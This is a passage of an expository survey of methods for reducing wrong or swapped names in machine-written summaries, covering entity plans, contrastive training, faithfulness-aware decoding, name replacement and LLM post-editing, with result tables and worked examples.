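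In one example, the footballer Luke Leahy had moved from Falkirk to Walsall. The model's plan contained "Liam Leahy" and "two", for a two-year contract. After the program deleted "Liam" and "two", the model wrote that Walsall had signed "Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer". The deletion removed the wrong first name, but also the contract length, which was correct according to the reference.

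Narayan and colleagues also asked people to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5 for 50 articles of each kind, with three ratings per summary.

| Training data and plan | No absent entities in reference: entity precision | No absent entities in reference: human rating | Some absent entities in reference: entity precision | Some absent entities in reference: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, plan unchanged | 75.1% | 4.13 | 35.7% | 3.31 |
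| All data, corrected plan | 94.3% | 4.09 | 74.6% | 3.53 |
| Filtered data, plan unchanged | 80.6% | 4.19 | 49.1% | 3.55 |
| Filtered data, corrected plan | 94.3% | 4.41 | 82.6% | 3.85 |

For articles whose references had no absent entities, correcting the plan of the model trained on all the data raised entity precision by 19 points, but the human rating fell from 4.13 to 4.09. None of the differences in human ratings on these articles was statistically significant. On the harder articles, filtering and correction together raised the rating from 3.31 to 3.85, a statistically significant increase, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 49.0 to 42.9.

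A plan made only of names from the source can't prevent the model from giving someone the wrong role, because it lists the names without the relations between them. Narayan and colleagues deliberately changed the plan for an article about Lord Browne, the former head of the oil company BP, to "Brent Crude | Unions" (Brent Crude is a type of oil). The model then attributed his comments to "the former chief executive of the Unions".

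Liu and Chen used plans containing only people's names to guide summaries of conversations. A user can list everyone in the conversation or choose one person to focus on. They also added two features to reduce confusion between people. One links all the words that refer to the same person, such as "Betty" and "she", and lets the model share information between them. The other creates 4,000 extra training examples by swapping two names of the same gender in both the conversation and its summary. The altered summary stays faithful to the altered conversation, so the model has to learn who did what from the text and not from the names.

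This is one of the few evaluations that counted actions credited to the wrong person, although it put them in the same category as other unfaithful statements. Analysts checked summaries of 50 conversations:

| Method | Summaries with missing information | Summaries with wrong references |
|---|---|---|
| BART without a plan | 17 | 11 |
| Plan with everyone's name | 6 | 11 |
| The same plan with both added features | 4 | 8 |

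The plan made summaries more complete but did not reduce wrong references. The added features may have helped, but a difference of three summaries could easily be due to chance. When the plan named only one person, the counts were 14 without the added features and 11 with them, so those summaries were no better than BART's on this measure.

### Training on wrong summaries

Ordinary training shows a model only references, so it never learns directly which summaries to avoid. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, added wrong summaries with a technique called contrastive learning. For each article, the model processes the reference, a paraphrase of it and several wrong versions. The training then pulls the vectors of the two correct summaries together and pushes the wrong ones away. For the reference r and its paraphrase q, the added loss is

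loss = −log( e^sim(r, q) / Σ e^sim(r, k) )

Here sim measures the similarity of two vectors, from −1 to 1, and the sum covers the paraphrase and all the wrong summaries.

Suppose the reference is "Reyes sued Cole", the paraphrase is "Cole was sued by Reyes" and the only wrong summary is "Shah sued Cole". If the reference has a similarity of 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the wrong summary, the loss is about 0.64. If its similarity to the wrong summary falls to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.37. Training to reduce the loss therefore encourages the model to represent the two lawsuits differently, even though the sentences share most of their words.

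Cao and Wang tried several ways to create the wrong summaries. One replaces a name in the reference with another of the same type from the article, to imitate in-source errors, more than half of which contained a name in their annotations. Like FactCC's training data, these examples can include "Shah sued Cole" but not the inversion "Cole sued Reyes". In other versions, BART fills in hidden names or rewrites the rest of a reference from a name onwards. The most successful version on XSum used the summariser's own outputs in which it had given a name or number a low probability. These outputs are more likely to contain invented names than swapped ones, because models can give swapped names a high probability.

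Gains on automatic metrics were small. Training BART against summaries with replaced names raised its score on QuestEval, a question-answering checker, from 33.09 to 33.30 on XSum and from 50.94 to 51.05 on CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-L fell by 1.5 points on XSum. An older technique, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of every token in a wrong summary. With the same name replacements, it produced lower QuestEval scores than ordinary training on both datasets. One likely reason is that most words in such a summary are correct, so the model learns to avoid them too.

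Three human judges saw clearer differences when they compared summaries from four methods with those from an ordinary BART, using 100 articles from each dataset. The table gives the share of summaries they found more or less faithful than BART's; the rest were ties.

| Method | XSum: better | XSum: worse | CNN/DailyMail: better | CNN/DailyMail: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidates with FactCC | 23.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
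| Unlikelihood training with invented names | 26.3% | 11.7% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| Contrastive training with summaries of other articles | 21.7% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 2.3% |
| Contrastive training with low-confidence summaries | 31.3% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 2.3% |

The judges did not rate the version trained on name replacements, so the table does not show whether training against swaps reduces them. On CNN/DailyMail, summaries of unrelated articles worked as well for negative examples as carefully selected mistakes. The model may have benefited there from contrastive training in general rather than from learning about particular errors.

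The judges also labeled errors as in-source or out-of-source, and contrastive training reduced both kinds. In-source errors include all misused source content, not only names. Contrastive training also replaced mistakes with the right information, rather than just deleting them, more often than the other methods in the table.

### Choosing words and candidates during generation

Some methods change only how the trained model selects its output. Beam search keeps several partial summaries at each step and continues the most likely ones. Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from a group of likely candidates. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* that beam search with many partial summaries produced the most faithful summaries and nucleus sampling the least faithful.

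They also proposed two ways to use checkers. One ranks the finished candidate summaries and picks the best. The other, lookahead, scores a possible continuation of the summary before the model chooses the next word. Both improved four automatic faithfulness scores and human ratings on two datasets. To avoid the extra computation, the researchers trained a model to write similarly faithful summaries by choosing the most likely word at each step.

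Selecting summaries by a checker's score can also exploit the checker's weaknesses. When Cao and Wang used FactCC to choose among PEGASUS's CNN/DailyMail candidates, the average FactCC score rose from 44.4 to 61.0, but the QuestEval score did not improve. They found that the method sometimes selected summaries with peculiar words that FactCC happened to rate highly. The human comparison for XSum shows that this kind of selection can still help, but a higher score from the checker used for selection is poor evidence of how much it helps.

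The same risk arises when developers use a checker to reward a large model during reinforcement learning, or to choose which of two outputs it should learn to prefer. If the checker accepts "Cole sued Reyes" when Reyes sued Cole, because every word occurs in the source, training won't discourage the reversal and may make such errors more common. A convincing test would have people or a different checker judge the outputs, and would count reversed roles separately.

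Context-aware decoding needs no checker. At each step, it computes every token's probability with and without the source and favours the tokens that the source makes more likely:

score = (1 + α) · log P(with source) − α · log P(without source)

The setting α controls the strength of the correction. With α = 1, a token's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the source, divided by its probability without the source. The figures below are invented.

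| Choice | With source | Without source | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" (right) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| "Japan" (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| "Reyes" (right) | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| "Cole" (wrong) | 0.55 | 0.0001 | 0.60 |

In the first pair, the person's name makes "Japan" more likely than "France", as in Naoki Tsukahara's altered biography, and the correction reverses this. In the second pair, the model chooses the first word of a summary of the lawsuit. Both names come from the source, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between them, and the correction makes the wrong name more likely. The method also runs the model twice for each token.

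### Replacing suspect names afterwards

Another approach corrects the finished summary. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen et al., 2021) creates alternative summaries by replacing names and quantities with others of the same type from the source, then uses a trained model to select among the alternatives.

Correction can turn an invented name into a swapped one. "Reyes sued Daniel Frost" should become "Reyes sued Cole", but "Reyes sued Shah" also names two people from the source. If the model picks Shah, entity precision rises from 1/2 to 1, but the summary is still wrong.

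A human evaluation by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this happens often. Four annotators judged summaries of 50 XSum articles.

| Method | Faithful | With out-of-source errors | With in-source errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 15% | 54% | 39% |
| BART with names replaced afterwards | 27% | 48% | 57% |
| Control codes | 28% | 41% | 37% |

Replacing names produced more faithful summaries, but also more summaries that misused source content. The figures imply that summaries with both kinds of error rose from 8% to 32%. Control codes produced about as many faithful summaries without increasing misuse of source content, but they hardly reduced it. With only 50 articles, the exact percentages are uncertain, but an increase from 39% to 57% is too large to ignore.

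Entity precision does not detect this side effect. On CNN/DailyMail, it can also make the problem look almost solved. BART scored 99.4% before Nan and colleagues filtered the data and 99.9% afterwards. Yet in the sample that Akani and colleagues examined, about one in ten names that matched the article appeared in the wrong context.

### Repeated editing by language models

A large language model can rewrite a whole sentence, so it isn't limited to exchanging names. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, had the same model act as critic and editor in separate sessions:

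1. The critic reads the article and the summary and rates the summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5.
2. If the rating is below 5, the editor rewrites the summary.
3. The critic rates the new version, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

The researchers compared four sets of instructions for the editor. It either edited directly or first found the unfaithful phrase, named the type of error from the FRANK list, or did both. They tested four models, including Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.3 70B.

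On the FRANK summaries, the version in which Llama first found the phrase raised the average QAFactEval score from 2.43 to 3.64. CompEdit, an earlier method that deletes unsupported entities, reached 2.68. But two other checkers, DAE and FactCC, showed only slight improvements from Llama's edits. On a second dataset, Llama's edits scored 2.67 on QAFactEval and human edits scored 2.55, but DAE scored the human edits higher. Because the checkers disagree, it is risky to rely on just one.

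The paper also reports "editing success rates" of up to 99.24%, but these give the share of unfaithful summaries that the editor changed, whether or not the change made them faithful. A small human evaluation with GPT-4 is more informative. After editing, judges found 203 of 292 summaries faithful (70%) when the editor had looked for both the phrase and the error type, 191 (65%) when it had looked only for the phrase, and 160 (55%) only for the type. The paper gives no matching count for the unedited summaries, so these figures don't show how many errors the editor fixed.

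Unusually, Lee and colleagues analysed entity errors separately, using 472 summaries in which the editor had correctly identified such an error. The average QAFactEval score after editing was 3.47 when the editor looked for both the erroneous phrase and the error type, and 3.23 when it looked only for the phrase. The FRANK category includes both wrong names and swapped roles, so the result does not show whether the method can repair swapped roles.

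Repeated editing can sometimes correct swapped entities. In one example, Dagenham & Redbridge had lost a football match to Leyton Orient and been relegated, but the original summary swapped the two clubs. The first edit still named Dagenham as the winner. The second corrected the result but wrongly said the club could still avoid relegation. The third added the relegation but contradicted itself by keeping that claim, and the fourth removed the contradiction.

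In another example, editing worsened a summary about a Russian bill on passports. The editor changed the wrong phrase in the first round and elaborated on that mistake in later rounds. The QAFactEval score fell from 3.86 after the first edit to 1.53 after the third, when the critic classified the summary as faithful. The critic's accuracy limits the reliability of the process because the critic determines when editing stops, and the best critic had a balanced accuracy of about 75%.

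Editing the summaries in the second dataset took Llama 32 hours on four graphics processors and CompEdit 1.3 hours on one. All the summaries came from older systems, because the researchers needed summaries that already had human labels. Errors by current language models may be subtler and harder to correct.

### Do the methods only make models copy more?

A summary that copies whole sentences from its source will rarely invent a name or reverse a role, so a method could improve faithfulness just by making the model copy more, without making it any better at rephrasing. In an extreme case from Zhang and colleagues' results, a BART model that had not yet learned to summarise had an entity precision of 92.6% on XSum, far above any of their trained models, because it mostly copied the article. Its ROUGE-1 was only 19.5.

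In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues gradually forced models to copy less and found through human evaluations that their summaries generally became less faithful.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) proposed a fairer comparison in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They measured how faithful summaries were at different levels of copying and drew a curve through the results. A new method has to beat the curve at its own level of copying, not just the original model. Suppose the curve gives 80% faithful summaries when models copy 60% of their words, and 90% when they copy 80%. A method that raises faithfulness from 80% to 86% but also raises copying from 60% to 80% is 4 points worse than simply copying more.

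By this standard, Ladhak and colleagues found that both an ordinary summariser and a recently proposed method for improving faithfulness fell below the curve. They then trained a selector to choose the most faithful and least copied summary for each article, and it did better than the curve. In human evaluations on two datasets, its summaries were more faithful than the ordinary summariser's, even though they copied less.

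ROUGE, the usual check for lost summary quality, can't replace this comparison. References in CNN/DailyMail stay close to the article's wording, so a model can copy more without lowering its ROUGE score. Zhang and colleagues counted names, which shows whether a model avoids them but not whether it copies the phrases around them.

The objection matters more for some uses than others. Someone checking a contract or a medical record may welcome more copying if it prevents mistakes, but a one-sentence news summary has to combine and rephrase statements from the article. Copying reliably preserves who did what only when the model copies whole statements. A model that copies fragments can still join one person's name to another person's action, as the older pointer-generator networks did.
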